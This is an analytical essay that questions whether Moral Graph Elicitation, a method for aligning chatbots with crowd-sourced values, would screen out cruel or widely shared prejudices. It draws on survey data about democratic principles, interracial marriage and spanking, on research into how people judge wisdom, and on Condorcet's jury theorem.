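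If an interviewer had asked Huck about his principles, he would probably have talked about honesty and other people's property. He might have mentioned Jim's words and how they made him feel if he had been asked for a story and what he noticed at the time. MGE's interviewer does ask for such stories. Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies in roughly this way, although he doesn't think sympathy should always win. He mentions the poet Wilfred Owen, an enthusiastic soldier who became almost a pacifist after what he saw in the First World War. But an interview would work like this only if the interviewer followed up on what the story brought up. The woman in the abortion interview said she now thinks of how others would feel. The interviewer picked this up in its next message, but her card left it out.

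### Removed or only hidden?

If developers trained a chatbot only on the cards, it would not learn some of what the interviewer left out. Nothing on the "Religious Adherence" card would lead a model to help only Christians, so the rewriting did remove that demand. The effect of "Protecting my community" is less clear. Suppose a user wants help with a petition to keep a refugee family from moving onto his street. The card doesn't say whether the family belongs to the community, so the model would have to decide, and it might exclude them, which the interview was supposed to prevent.

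People don't always apply general principles as those principles suggest. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They first asked whether the voters agreed with five general statements, including that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%.

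They then asked about ten applications of these principles, and the consensus disappeared. None of the ten got the same answer from 90% of voters. In the Southern sample, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor of their city. Highly educated people gave the most democratic answers, but even among them, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote in referendums on tax-supported projects. Party affiliation made a negligible difference to the answers.

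If Prothro and Grigg had asked only about the general statements, they could have reported that Democrats and Republicans almost all agreed, and they would have missed the people who wanted to keep Black candidates off the ballot. Their figures don't show what Americans think now, and *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, a later critique, notes that the study covered only two small cities. People also behaved better than their opinions in one respect. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of the Southern city, and white residents didn't try to obstruct him. But the study shows that even when almost everyone accepts a principle, they can still disagree widely about how it applies to specific cases.

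The designers would reply that their cards are specific. They want more comprehensive values, which show how to balance one concern with another, and they reject values that bridge differences by being "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid". They split honesty, for instance, into three separate cards for qualifying claims to fit the evidence, choosing words that others won't misread, and speaking in line with one's authentic self. They criticise a rival method, which collects short comments from the public, for producing principles like "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

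This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but a card can be precise about what to notice without specifying whom it covers. "Protecting my community" might list signs that a neighbour is in trouble, people to call in an emergency, and occasions when the whole street needs to act together. Two neighbours could both follow this card while one helped the refugee family settle in and the other organised the petition. The same can happen with authority. When the designers compare ways to guide a chatbot's answer about abortion, they set the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside a participant's criterion of helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. The criterion is clearer than a word like "authority", but it no longer requires her to obey anyone.

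A comprehensive value would balance the community's safety with the needs of the refugee family. MGE might well produce one if the family's needs are on someone's card or GPT-4 adds them to a story. To find out whether a card only hides a disagreement, the designers could follow Prothro and Grigg and ask people about particular cases. If everyone who endorsed "Protecting my community" then agreed about the petition, the card would have settled the question. If half of them wanted ChatGPT to help write it, the interview would have kept their disagreement off the card without resolving it.

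Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who led a large study of race relations in the United States, was more optimistic about general principles. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), he describes a conflict within each American between the "American Creed", made up of high national and Christian ideals, and the valuations that guide them in particular situations. He argues that people assume more general and timeless valuations are morally higher, so they try to present their specific attitudes as following from the general ones. If an inconsistency is exposed in public, they feel a need to resolve it. Giving up the specific attitude brings them closer to everyone else who shares the ideal, while trying to change the ideal makes their disagreement with those people increasingly explicit. On this view, an interview that leads people from a prejudice to a general value might give them a reason to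 abandon the prejudice.

The sociologist Robert Merton is less confident. In *Discrimination and the American Creed*, he writes that the creed was safe from direct attack in some regions but did not bind people in practice. Many people affirmed it on ceremonial occasions but systematically denied it in their conduct.

Myrdal's argument also depends on people noticing the conflict, and a review of his book on the website Teaching American History praises him for showing how prejudice disguises it. The conflict was briefly visible in the abortion interview, when the woman approved of helping people follow their religion but refused to help Muslims and Buddhists follow theirs. The interviewer could have asked her how these views fit together. She might have decided that the general value mattered more, or rejected it and asked for a card about Christianity. Instead, the interviewer told her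 that the card was only about her own interactions with ChatGPT, so she never had to choose. That question would have given the pressure Myrdal described a chance to work, though it would probably also have passed more disagreement on to the voters.

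## Does asking which value is wiser favor kinder values?

If a cruel value gets through the interviews, whether the vote filters it out depends on what the voters mean by "wiser". Klingefjord and colleagues chose this word because they think that for most people it "provides the right intuitions" about how to compare values.

One can reasonably argue that asking which value is wiser favors kinder values, because when people call someone wise, part of what they ordinarily mean is that she cares about others. The participants in MGE are ordinary people, so they will probably use the word this way. A cruel value should therefore lose to a kinder one when people compare them for wisdom, even if it would have won a vote on which value they preferred. For example, a father who shouts at his children may prefer his own way of raising them and still admit that his patient mother-in-law is wiser about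 children than he is.

If this is right, MGE could rank a cruel value lower even if most people hold it, as a moral filter would. But people may give kindness little weight when they judge wisdom, or the voters may use "wiser" in some other sense. They may also link wisdom to kindness but fail to see that a particular value is unkind.

### What people mean by "wise"

The philosopher Jason Swartwood, in *The Psychology of Wisdom*, distinguishes practical wisdom, a deep grasp of how we ought to live, from theoretical wisdom, a deep grasp of how things are. He imagines a scientist, Glenda, who has mastered everything from physics to psychology but is "casually cruel and thoughtless". She has theoretical wisdom but lacks practical wisdom. Swartwood also thinks that the idea of practical wisdom includes an "ought". It would be strange to say that your mother is wise about how to act in tough situations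 but that nobody has any reason to be like her. If voters mean practical wisdom when they call a value wiser, they can't consistently also think it wrong to live by that value.

The psychologists Nic Weststrate and Michel Ferrari and the sociologist Monika Ardelt asked 209 Americans and Canadians to name wise figures from history. *Psychologists uncover list of characteristics shared across cultures in N. America* (2016), a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that participants named over 100 figures, with Gandhi, Jesus, Lincoln and Martin Luther King among the most common. Another 202 Americans then rated how similar the most popular figures were. The figures fell into a practical group that included Lincoln and Benjamin Franklin, a philosophical group that included Socrates and Solomon, and a benevolent group that included Martin Luther King and Mother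 Teresa.

Participants often rated the benevolent and philosophical figures as wiser than the practical ones, which supports the argument. But 70% of the examples represented practical wisdom, while only 32% represented benevolence and 12% philosophical wisdom. (These add up to more than 100%, presumably because some examples counted twice.) Weststrate concludes that there is more than one way to be wise. If benevolence is only one of them, a shrewd and ruthless leader might still count as wise. Judgments of wisdom would filter out cruelty only if people counted a lack of kindness against someone's wisdom, whatever their other strengths.

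*Beliefs about the relationships between personality and intelligence* cites a 2002 study by Paulhus and colleagues for the finding that people regularly suggest King, Gandhi and Mother Teresa when asked for famous examples of an intelligent person. The Paulhus Lab's page about this research, *Intelligence*, lists "Moral" as one of five types of intelligent person that people have in mind. Few people would say that kindness is part of what "intelligent" means, so when people name Mother Teresa as wise, they may also partly be naming someone they admire.

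This might not matter much for MGE. If people call whatever they admire wise, they will still judge a value that disgusts them less wise. But then their existing moral views filter it out, and the word "wiser" adds little to them.

The most detailed evidence comes from Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*. About 2,650 people compared a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and several others, including themselves. They judged how likely each was to do 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings, when facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They also rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each person was.

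Their answers mostly reflected two qualities. The first, which Rudnev and colleagues call reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. The table shows how strongly each quality correlated with the ratings, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

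| Rated as | Reflective orientation | Socio-emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Wise | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.33 |

People therefore associated wisdom with concern for others, but only about half as strongly as with careful thinking. In this respect, "wise" was much closer to "knowledgeable" than to "understanding".

Even the 0.23 overstates the role of concern. Participants who thought someone reflective usually thought that person considerate too, perhaps because they had a good impression of the person overall. When Rudnev and colleagues compared people who seemed equally reflective, the more considerate ones were rated slightly less wise. For instance, the teacher and the scientist seemed about equally reflective and the teacher seemed more considerate, but participants rated the scientist wiser. Consideration raised wisdom ratings a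 little only among people who already seemed highly reflective. The people rated wisest scored high on both qualities.

The penalty for being considerate appeared in five of the eight regions. In North America, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. That region is the most relevant here because MGE's participants were American, though this sample consisted of university students from Canada and the United States. The result suggests that, when two people seem equally thoughtful, Americans might not see the kinder one as either more or less wise.

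The study doesn't measure how people respond to cruelty, because none of the people its participants compared was cruel. A scientist who rarely notices how his colleagues feel isn't being cruel to them, and a torturer may notice his victim's feelings very well. People could give little credit for extra consideration and still refuse to call a sadist wise. I expect most would refuse, for the reasons Swartwood gives, but the study doesn't test this.

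### Cruelty that looks like self-control

In Rudnev and colleagues' study, the individual traits that best predicted wisdom ratings were thinking logically, thinking about the issue in many ways, applying experience and controlling one's emotions. Someone can do all of these and still treat other people terribly.

The father who replaced shouting with a week of cold silence is an example. He used to lose his temper, and now he stays calm, has learned from experience and thinks several days ahead. His children may be more miserable than before, but a story about the change would show him improving at most of the things people associate with wisdom. A reader could call him wiser in the ordinary sense of the word.

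Huck Finn has the opposite problem. He protects Jim because of a feeling that he attributes to weakness. If GPT-4 told his story in those terms, some readers might think he lost his nerve.

So the ordinary meaning of "wise" probably helps most in filtering out hot-tempered cruelty. It may help less with the cruelty of a calm official who has thought the matter through and regards pity as a weakness. Many cruelties that people defend as necessary are calm and considered in this way.

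The designers could ask whether the person in the story became more understanding, or kinder, instead of wiser. Judging by the table, "understanding" would give more weight to concern for others. But a value can be kind and foolish, as when a parent gives in to every demand, so a chatbot trained on answers about kindness might become indulgent. Asking about kindness would also mean the designers had decided in advance which values should win, when they wanted the participants to decide.

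### A cruel pair that fits the definition

The argument also holds only if voters use "wiser" in its ordinary sense, but the designers want them to use a special one. They "mean a specific thing by wiser", which is that the new value replaces the old one by clarifying it or by balancing it adequately with other important values. They have GPT-4 write the stories to convey this meaning.

To see whether this definition could exclude a cruel value, imagine a school rowing captain with two cards. The first, "Keeping the Team Strong", lists strengths that each rower brings, moments when they cover for one another, and pride in what they do together. The second, "Driving Out the Weak Early", lists the first signs that a boy can't keep up, chances to make him miserable enough to leave, and the hardness of those who remain. The captain thinks this hardness is noble in itself, so the designers can't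 dismiss it as just a means to winning races.

GPT-4 could write a transition story for this pair using the same steps that it used for discipline and curiosity. First it would identify what both values are really about, perhaps pride in a crew that never lets itself down. Then it would explain what the captain had missed, which is that a crew's strength depends on who is in the boat, and that his patience with struggling boys had only delayed the inevitable. Finally it would revise the entries, so that noticing each rower's strengths becomes noticing who has too few. The captain could honestly say that the new value showed him what he had been after all along and that he no longer needs the old one. For him, the second card is wiser by definition. (GPT-4 might refuse to write this story or tone it down, but then the model would be the filter.)

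The words "adequately" and "important" come closest to a moral requirement in the definition. They do little to favor kinder values, because the definition depends on what a particular person considers wiser. The captain decides which other values are important and whether he has balanced them adequately. He may not need to balance anything, since clarifying the old value is enough.

Perhaps the philosophers behind the definition could do better. Taylor's epistemic gain has to repair an error or omission, and a critic would say that the captain's new value has an enormous omission, the misery of the boys he drives out. The captain would reply that his old value omitted the efforts of the other rowers, which one weak boy could waste. The story is also easy to reverse, and the captain in each version thinks he has corrected a mistake. In the reversed version, a captain who used to drive boys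 out meets one of them years later, hears what that season did to him, and sees what he had failed to notice.

To choose between them, someone has to judge which omission is worse. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a gain of this kind as one where "many people would consider" the person to have learned something. That description relies on the crowd's judgment, which we were trying to assess. A stricter test would require the captain to stand by his new value after hearing from everyone it affected. Some captains would change their minds after listening to the boy, but others would keep the value and be proud of keeping it.

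Chang's idea of a more comprehensive value is more promising, because such a value would have to show when the crew's speed should come first and when a struggling boy's needs should. "Driving Out the Weak Early" gives the captain no guidance on when to put the boy first, because it ignores the boy's needs. A better candidate would be a third card about finding him another role or letting him leave without humiliation. But this approach works only if his needs are among the things to be balanced. The captain could also claim to have considered them, because a short, brutal week is kinder than a season of failure.

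So neither idea, as the designers use it, rules out the crueler card. The designers could repair the definition by requiring a wiser value to take account of the interests of everyone it affects. That would exclude the captain's card, but it would add the moral standard that the definition lacks.

Only voters who follow the definition loosely can protect the boy. A voter who asks only whether the captain became clearer about what he wanted may well answer yes, but a voter who thinks he has become a horrible man, and that horrible men aren't wise, will answer no. The better voters learn the intended meaning from the stories, the less the ordinary meaning of "wise" can protect the boy.

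### Judging a stranger's change of heart

Voters do have one advantage over the captain, which is that the story isn't about them. Grossmann's review *Wisdom and How to Cultivate It* reports that people think more wisely in situations that encourage a less self-centred viewpoint. A researcher writing on the website Evidence-Based Wisdom says anecdotes suggest that even people famous for their wisdom were wiser in some contexts than in others.

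Reading about a stranger who shames his son could help a father who does the same. At home, the father is tired and embarrassed by his son's marks. When he reads about the stranger, he has no pride to protect and might notice how the other child feels. If the story then describes a change to a gentler approach, he might recognise it as an improvement before he realises that it applies to him.

I think this is the best reason to expect a wisdom vote to differ from a popularity vote, but MGE only partly uses the effect. Its designers choose stories close to each participant's own value, so the father may recognise himself at once and become defensive. A first-person story gives the reader some distance from his own life, but it tells events from the captain's or the father's point of view, so the boy's feelings appear only if the narrator mentions them.

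The stories might also help by giving people reasons. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about discipline may both mind if a child gets hurt, so a story that showed the harm could move them in the same direction. The published story about discipline and curiosity doesn't do this, because its narrator considers only what each value did for him. None of the steps that produced the story included a question about how either value affected anyone else. A story about the rowing captain could follow the same pattern and end with him feeling calmer and prouder.

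### When the judge shares the cruel outlook

Suppose two men read about a young teacher at a boarding school who at first sat with new boys when they cried at night. Later he decided that comfort only prolonged their homesickness, and he began to punish them for crying. One reader was unhappy at such a school and thinks the teacher has become callous. The other believes harsh treatment made a man of him, and thinks the teacher has finally grown up.

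Both readers use "wiser" in its ordinary sense, and they may agree that a wise person cares about children, but they disagree about what that care requires. As Swartwood explains, wisdom is a grasp of how we ought to live, so a person's judgments about who is wise depend on their beliefs about how to live. If the second reader's view is the common one, the story about punishment will win the vote. The wisdom question would then give the same result as the popularity vote it was supposed to improve on.

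This seems to me the most serious weakness in the argument. The word "wiser" can lead people away from a cruel value only if they already have some other belief or feeling that counts against it. The shouting father does, because he admires his mother-in-law's patience, but the second reader may not.

Most people are probably somewhere between these two. They hold some harsh views and some humane ones, and haven't compared them carefully. For them, the question could make a real difference, since it asks them to think about a whole life instead of defending a habit. But people may admit some faults more easily than others. In Rudnev and colleagues' study, participants rated themselves as less reflective than most of the people usually considered wise, including the doctor and the scientist, but more considerate than most of them. Someone who sees himself this way might readily accept that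 he was rash, but need more persuading that he was unkind.

The designers could easily test whether the word "wiser" makes a difference. They could show a random half of the participants stories about someone moving from one value to another and ask whether the person became wiser, then ask the other half which of the two values they prefer. Some pairs would set a popular cruel value against a kinder one. If the kinder value did better with the first group, the wording itself would be filtering out some cruel values. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't want votes about which value people "arbitrarily" prefer, but they report no comparison of this kind, so we don't know how much the answers to the two questions differ.

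### Whose feelings count

Even someone who believes that wisdom includes kindness may not be thinking of kindness to everyone. A foreman on a building site, for example, might notice when one of his crew is limping, visit him in hospital and make sure his family gets his wages, while migrant labourers on the same site sleep in an unheated shed and go unpaid when it rains. If he had once treated everyone coldly and now looked after "his men", most readers would say he had become wiser and kinder. They would be right about how he treats the crew, but he may have paid the crew's wages by cutting the labourers' pay, and readers might not be told that.

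The preface by Sternberg, Nusbaum and Glück to their book *Applying Wisdom to Contemporary World Problems* reports that most wisdom researchers think wisdom involves seeking a common good. Whether this guards against cruel values depends on who is included in that common good. The foreman, for example, seeks the common good of a group that excludes the labourers.

One detail in Rudnev and colleagues' study suggests that ordinary judgments of wisdom may not correct for this. Participants considered 19 things, including favouring one's own group, which the researchers describe as arguably morally ambiguous. The researchers dropped three other items from their main analysis and found that, with minor exceptions, the remaining 16 went with higher ratings of wisdom. Unless favouritism was one of the exceptions, people thought that those who favour their own group were, if anything, wiser. The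 general good impression that linked so many of the answers may explain this, so I wouldn't conclude that people admire favouritism, but the result gives no sign that they think it makes someone less wise.

I therefore expect the word "wiser" to help most when the cruelty is visible and the victim is someone the voters already care about, such as a child in an ordinary family. Much of what people ask chatbots about fits that description, including the homework question. The evidence gives much less reason to expect the word to help the labourers in the shed. Asking who became wiser might remind voters of a concern they already have, but none of these studies shows that it extends their concern to people they had left out.

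Two versions of the foreman's story could test this, with the same suffering in each. One group of voters would read that he pays for the crew's wages by leaving some of the crew in the unheated shed, and another group would read that he leaves the migrant labourers there. If voters called him wiser only when the labourers were in the shed, their idea of wisdom would include kindness, but only towards some people.

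## What happens when most people on both sides share a prejudice?

Suppose most voters would call the foreman wiser for looking after his crew at the labourers' expense. A bigger crowd, or one drawn from both political parties, might not correct them. Condorcet's jury theorem gives some support for relying on a bigger crowd, but only if most people already judge well.

### Adding more voters

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which is about a group that decides by majority vote on a question with one right answer. It assumes that each member has the same chance of being right and that no member's error makes another's more likely. If each member's chance of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

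If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, every extra pair of voters makes a wrong majority more likely. If 60% of a population judges a cruel value wiser than a humane one, a voter picked at random favors the cruel value with probability 0.6. Among three such voters, all three favor it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The cruel value therefore wins with probability 0.648. This rises to about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101.

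A bigger sample gives a more accurate picture of what the population thinks, whether or not the population is right. Klingefjord and colleagues want MGE to be scalable, meaning that the values should get wiser as more people take part. But on a question where most people are prejudiced, more participants could make the result worse.

Voters who share a prejudice also tend to make the same mistake for the same reason. If a thousand people learned as children that a certain group is dirty, their votes contain little more evidence about that group than the one lesson they all heard. Reading the same persuasive story could have a similar effect. So even where most people judge well on average, a large majority is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests if its members all got their opinion from the same source.

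These numbers all assume that a simple majority is enough to record an edge. Under the stricter rule, which drops an edge if 10% or more of voters oppose it, a cruel value with 60% support would get an edge from 11 voters only about 3% of the time, and from 101 voters practically never. But if 95% of people favor the cruel value and nobody is unsure, it gets an edge from 15 voters about 83% of the time, and from 101 voters about 99% of the time. The stricter rule moves the tipping point from half the population to about nine in ten, and beyond that point extra voters again make the wrong result more certain.

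### Adding the other party

Suppose the crowd consists of two parties of equal size. The table shows what would happen if votes exactly matched opinion in each party and nobody was unsure. The percentages are the shares who judge the cruel value wiser.

| First party | Second party | All voters | Simple majority | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Cruel value wins | No edge |
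| 80% | 20% | 50% | No edge | No edge |
| 95% | 45% | 70% | Cruel value wins | No edge |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Cruel value wins | Cruel value wins |

When 80% of one party and 20% of the other favor the cruel value, the vote is tied and the designers would leave the edge out. In a small sample, chance could break the tie under the simple majority rule, but the stricter rule would almost always leave the edge out. When 60% of each party favor the cruel value, a researcher looking for agreement across party lines would count the result as a success, because most Republicans and most Democrats favor the same value.

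The third row shows that a simple majority doesn't always stop a partisan prejudice either. Most of the second party reject the cruel value, but the first party is so united behind it that the value wins anyway. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it gave no special weight to edges on which Republicans and Democrats agree, and only looked for little disagreement overall. Also requiring a majority within each party would remove the third row's edge, but it wouldn't change the first row or the last.

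Requiring agreement across party lines screens out prejudices that the parties disagree about, but not those they share. Someone who fears that a chatbot will adopt one party's contempt for the other still has good reason to want both parties to vote. But parties mostly disagree about things they have fought over, so having both vote doesn't protect a group that neither has ever defended. Prothro and Grigg, for instance, found that party made a negligible difference to the answers of the voters they surveyed, many of whom would have kept Black candidates off the ballot.

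### Marriage between Black and white Americans

Gallup has asked Americans since 1958 whether they approve of marriage between Black and white people. *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) gives the full results up to 2007, and *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (Gallup, 2021) adds the most recent figure in the table. The last two columns treat each poll as a vote on an edge between a value that favors such marriages and one that opposes them. "For" means that the edge would point to the value that favors them.

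| Year | Approve | Disapprove | Simple majority | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 94% | Against | Against |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% | Against | No edge |
| 1978 | 36% | 54% | Against | No edge |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% | No edge | No edge |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% | For | No edge |
| 2007 | 77% | 17% | For | No edge |
| 2021 | 94% | 6% at most | For | For |

Disapproval of interracial marriage is a good candidate for a popular opinion in recent American history that a moral filter should have caught. Some people may have disapproved without wanting to punish the couples or wishing them harm, but the disapproval went along with laws that banned these marriages in parts of the country until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1967.

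In 1958, the prejudice would have passed even the stricter rule. Carroll gives no figures by party, but both parties must have shared it. Even if everyone who approved had belonged to one party, and that party had made up only a third of the sample, just 12% of its members would have approved. A Republican and a Democrat picked at random would almost certainly have agreed.

After that, the stricter rule would have done better than a simple majority. By 1968 it would have stopped endorsing the prejudice, which a simple majority would still have endorsed even a decade later. But the stricter rule would not yet have endorsed the humane value in 2007, when more than three in four people approved. For at least 39 years, it would not have identified either value as wiser.

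Dividing the voters in other ways would have exposed the disagreement sooner. According to Gallup, 64% of people under 30 approved in 1991, but only 27% of those aged 50 and over. In the South, 33% approved, compared with 60% in the West. Opinion also differed greatly by race, the division that matters most for the people the prejudice harmed. So to show that a value has broad support, the designers should check several divisions, not only the one between the parties. In 1958, though, hardly any division would have helped, because so few people dissented.

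The later polls are somewhat encouraging. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that approval rose by at least 30 percentage points within every generation between 1991 and 2011. Younger people replacing older ones explains part of the national change, but many people must also have changed their minds. So people can give up a prejudice that is widely shared. But these people had twenty years to do so, while a participant in MGE has about 15 minutes.

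### Spanking

Spanking is a more recent example, and closer to the question about homework. In the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, the share who agreed that it is "sometimes necessary to discipline a child with a good, hard spanking" fell from about 83.5% in 1986 to 70.2% in 2014 (HuffPost Canada, 2015). By 2018 it was roughly 66%, according to Policastro, a researcher at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga.

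Whether spanking is cruel depends partly on how hard and how often the parent does it, and most people who agreed with the statement would deny that they were endorsing cruelty. But the statement says "hard", and a small child might well suffer seriously when hit hard by the person she depends on. If so, a majority accepted a cruel practice because they thought it necessary.

Both parties seem to have shared this view until recently. TeachingWithData's *Majority of Americans Still Support The Use of Spanking* (2014) summarises an analysis of the survey in which support was higher among Republicans. PJ Media's *Statistics on Spanking in America* (2016) puts support at 80% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. PJ Media is a conservative commentary site, not a polling organisation, so its exact figures deserve some caution, but they fit the overall level of support in the General Social Survey.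 If they are about right, a simple majority vote would have recorded spanking as the wiser choice, while the stricter rule would have recorded nothing.

A different survey suggests that liberals and conservatives now increasingly disagree about spanking. In Deseret News' *Which Americans support spanking kids?* (2021), nearly 68% of conservatives and 47% of moderates agreed to some extent that spanking may be needed, while nearly 62% of liberals did not believe it was. A vote between equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would now be close to a tie, and the designers would probably drop the edge.

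So including both sides would protect the child from an endorsement of spanking only after many people on one side had already turned against it. Something other than the counting rule must have persuaded the liberals. If neither side has begun to turn against some other cruel practice, a vote held today would still show both sides endorsing it.

### Why a shared prejudice leaves no cycle

The Meaning Alignment Institute, which designed MGE, wrote that the process should resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities" and that nobody should use it to decide which of two groups wins. The Institute relies on the interview and the question about wisdom to keep out fights between groups, and hopes that any that get through will show up as cycles.

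Condorcet also showed that majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on values A, B and C. The first group prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two groups to one. A cycle like this needs groups that disagree in a particular pattern, and no group can be a majority by itself.

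Suppose the designers had run MGE in 1958, with an advice columnist in place of ChatGPT. A young white woman writes that she wants to marry a Black colleague and asks what to do. The participants' values cards include "Marrying for Love", "Sparing Your Parents Shame" and "Keeping to Your Own". Out of 100 voters, 94 rank "Keeping to Your Own" as the wisest of the three, followed by "Sparing Your Parents Shame" and then "Marrying for Love". The other six rank them in the reverse order. Each pairwise vote therefore splits 94 to six, so all the arrows lead towards "Keeping to Your Own", and the graph has no cycle that might reveal a problem.

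Better organised opponents would not change this. If more than half the voters rank the values in the same order, they decide every pair, and an order without loops can't produce a cycle. Even 40 determined opponents out of 100 would just lose three votes by 60 to 40. Under the stricter rule their opposition would remove all three edges, but then the limit on disagreement would have protected the couple, without any help from cycles. (In practice different people vote on different pairs, so a small sample might produce a cycle by luck, but that wouldn't be a sign of prejudice.)

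Cycles could therefore reveal a struggle between groups of similar strength, but most persecution isn't that kind of struggle. The victims are often few, absent, or unrepresented, and their persecutors don't see a struggle. In 1958, most of the 94% probably didn't think they were voting for their group's interests. They would have said sincerely that they were giving the young woman good advice.

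A graph without cycles might even lead the designers to trust a prejudice more. The institute imagines that Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, while Betty judges Carla's wiser still. It suggests that Alice's vote might then count for Carla's value too, since Alice evidently trusts Betty's judgment, and that this seems "especially fair" when the graph has no cycles. The designers could choose how far votes pass along such a chain. In the 1958 graph, a woman who wrote "Marrying for Love" might reluctantly accept that sparing one's parents shame is wiser. Her vote would then pass along the chain to "Keeping to Your Own", which she might have rejected if asked directly.

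Chains could also lead out of a prejudice, which is probably what the designers intend. A father who would reject "Marrying for Love" outright might still agree that worrying about how his grandchildren will be treated is wiser than worrying about what the neighbours think. Someone who already worries about the grandchildren might agree that it is wiser to stand by the couple and help them. If enough people accept each step, a value that few of them would have chosen at first could rank highest. Chains can lead towards kinder or crueler values depending on how people judge each step, and those judgments may contain the same prejudice.

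Klingefjord and colleagues say that MGE could not resolve a cycle if one did appear. They suggest giving people separate models that suit their own values, or using another method such as voting. Neither would help much against a prejudice, because a vote would follow the majority's view and separate models would give the prejudiced user a chatbot that agrees with him.

### Are there such prejudices today?

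In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two arguments that our own society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. His arguments are a reason not to be confident that a modern crowd, so long after 1958, has few cruel values that both parties share.

His first argument is inductive. Most societies in history did terrible things they thought acceptable, such as keeping slaves, and their members were usually as confident as we are that they lived decently. It would be surprising if ours were the first to make no such mistake.

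The second argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society can go badly wrong in many different ways. It might be mistaken about whose suffering counts, what harms them, or what it owes to people far away or not yet born. Each mistake may seem unlikely, but a society has to avoid all of them to avoid catastrophe. If there were ten possible mistakes, each with an independent 10% chance of being real, the chance of at least one would be about 65%.

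The second argument is weaker if the mistakes are not independent. A society with free speech and a habit of listening to complaints might be less likely to make any of them than one that silences its critics. The inductive argument also does not show that nobody noticed the mistakes at the time. Slaves knew that slavery was wrong for them, and Montaigne objected to torture when the officials around him practised it. Some people today make similar objections to how we treat farm animals or prisoners. The wrong Williams has in mind may therefore be one that a few people already recognise and most dismiss.

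A moral filter and a consensus filter give different results when most people on both sides share a prejudice. If Williams is even roughly right, some values that are popular today are cruel, and a graph built now could be recording one as wise. We couldn't tell from the graph, because the participants and most of the people checking their work would see nothing wrong with the value.

The designers, Klingefjord and colleagues, partly concede this, writing that even if MGE finds some of the wisest human values, it is "limited by the extent of human moral progress and wisdom", and may do poorly where no humans have become wise. But in 1958 some people already had the better value, so MGE's success would have depended on whether the other 94% recognised it when they saw it on a card.

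Williams recommends putting more effort into finding our moral mistakes and staying flexible, so that we can change course quickly once we find them. MGE suits this well in one respect, because its designers can run it again. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed that users who find a case the chatbot handles badly could update the graph by saying which values they wish it had used. That would correct many ordinary faults. But if users share the prejudice, they will approve of the chatbot's prejudiced advice and won't correct it.

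### Asking for a verdict and asking for a reason

The designers could object that none of these polls resembles MGE. Respondents to Gallup and the General Social Survey judged a practice, whereas MGE participants describe the values behind their opinions. The Meaning Alignment Institute makes this criticism of the World Values Survey, in which 60,000 people around the world say whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." The institute thinks there might be much more agreement if people were also asked why.

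This is a serious reply. A father who told Gallup in 1958 that he disapproved might have told MGE's interviewer he feared his grandchildren would be bullied at school. His card would then be about sparing children hardship. If he read a story about a man who shared his fear but came to think it wiser to stand by his daughter and make his home safe for her children, he might well say the man had become wiser. Enough fathers like him could produce a humane edge in a population where 94% disapproved. Myrdal similarly hoped that people's general ideals would win over their specific prejudices.

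The trial provides some support for the idea that people with harsh views can still recognise a gentle value. Participants who answered the homework question broadly agreed that it was wiser to understand the child's concerns first. If they resembled American adults in general, many of them would also have agreed that a child sometimes needs a hard spanking.

But the same people may have kept the harsh value alongside the gentle one. A mother can think curiosity is the best way to get homework done and still spank her son for lying. Nobody asked the participants about spanking, so their votes don't show that they would choose the gentle value when they thought spanking was necessary.

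A kinder card can also leave the advice unchanged, as with "Protecting my community" and the refugee family. If "Sparing Children Hardship" had won in 1958, the columnist could have followed it faithfully by telling the young woman not to marry, for the sake of her future children. "Keeping to Your Own" would have led to the same advice.

The institute also admits in a footnote that a rule doesn't always have a value beneath it. In such cases, it says, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the user. If a man disapproves of mixed marriages simply because everyone he knows does, he might end up with a card about family dinners, which voters could endorse without addressing his prejudice.

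To find out who is right, the designers could run MGE on a question where most participants in both parties favor a harsh answer. They might recruit parents who mostly agree with the General Social Survey's statement on spanking, and record each parent's answer and party beforehand. The chatbot could be given a question from a father who asks whether to spank his six-year-old for lying. If parents who approve of spanking still judged a gentler value wiser, that would support the designers' reply.

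They would then need to see what advice a model gives when it uses the winning values. This wouldn't require training a new model, because Klingefjord and colleagues have shown how to prompt GPT-4 to choose suitable cards from the graph and use them to answer a user. The same model should also answer without any cards, since its training might make it advise against spanking regardless of what the parents had said. A third version could use the cards that won a plain popularity vote.

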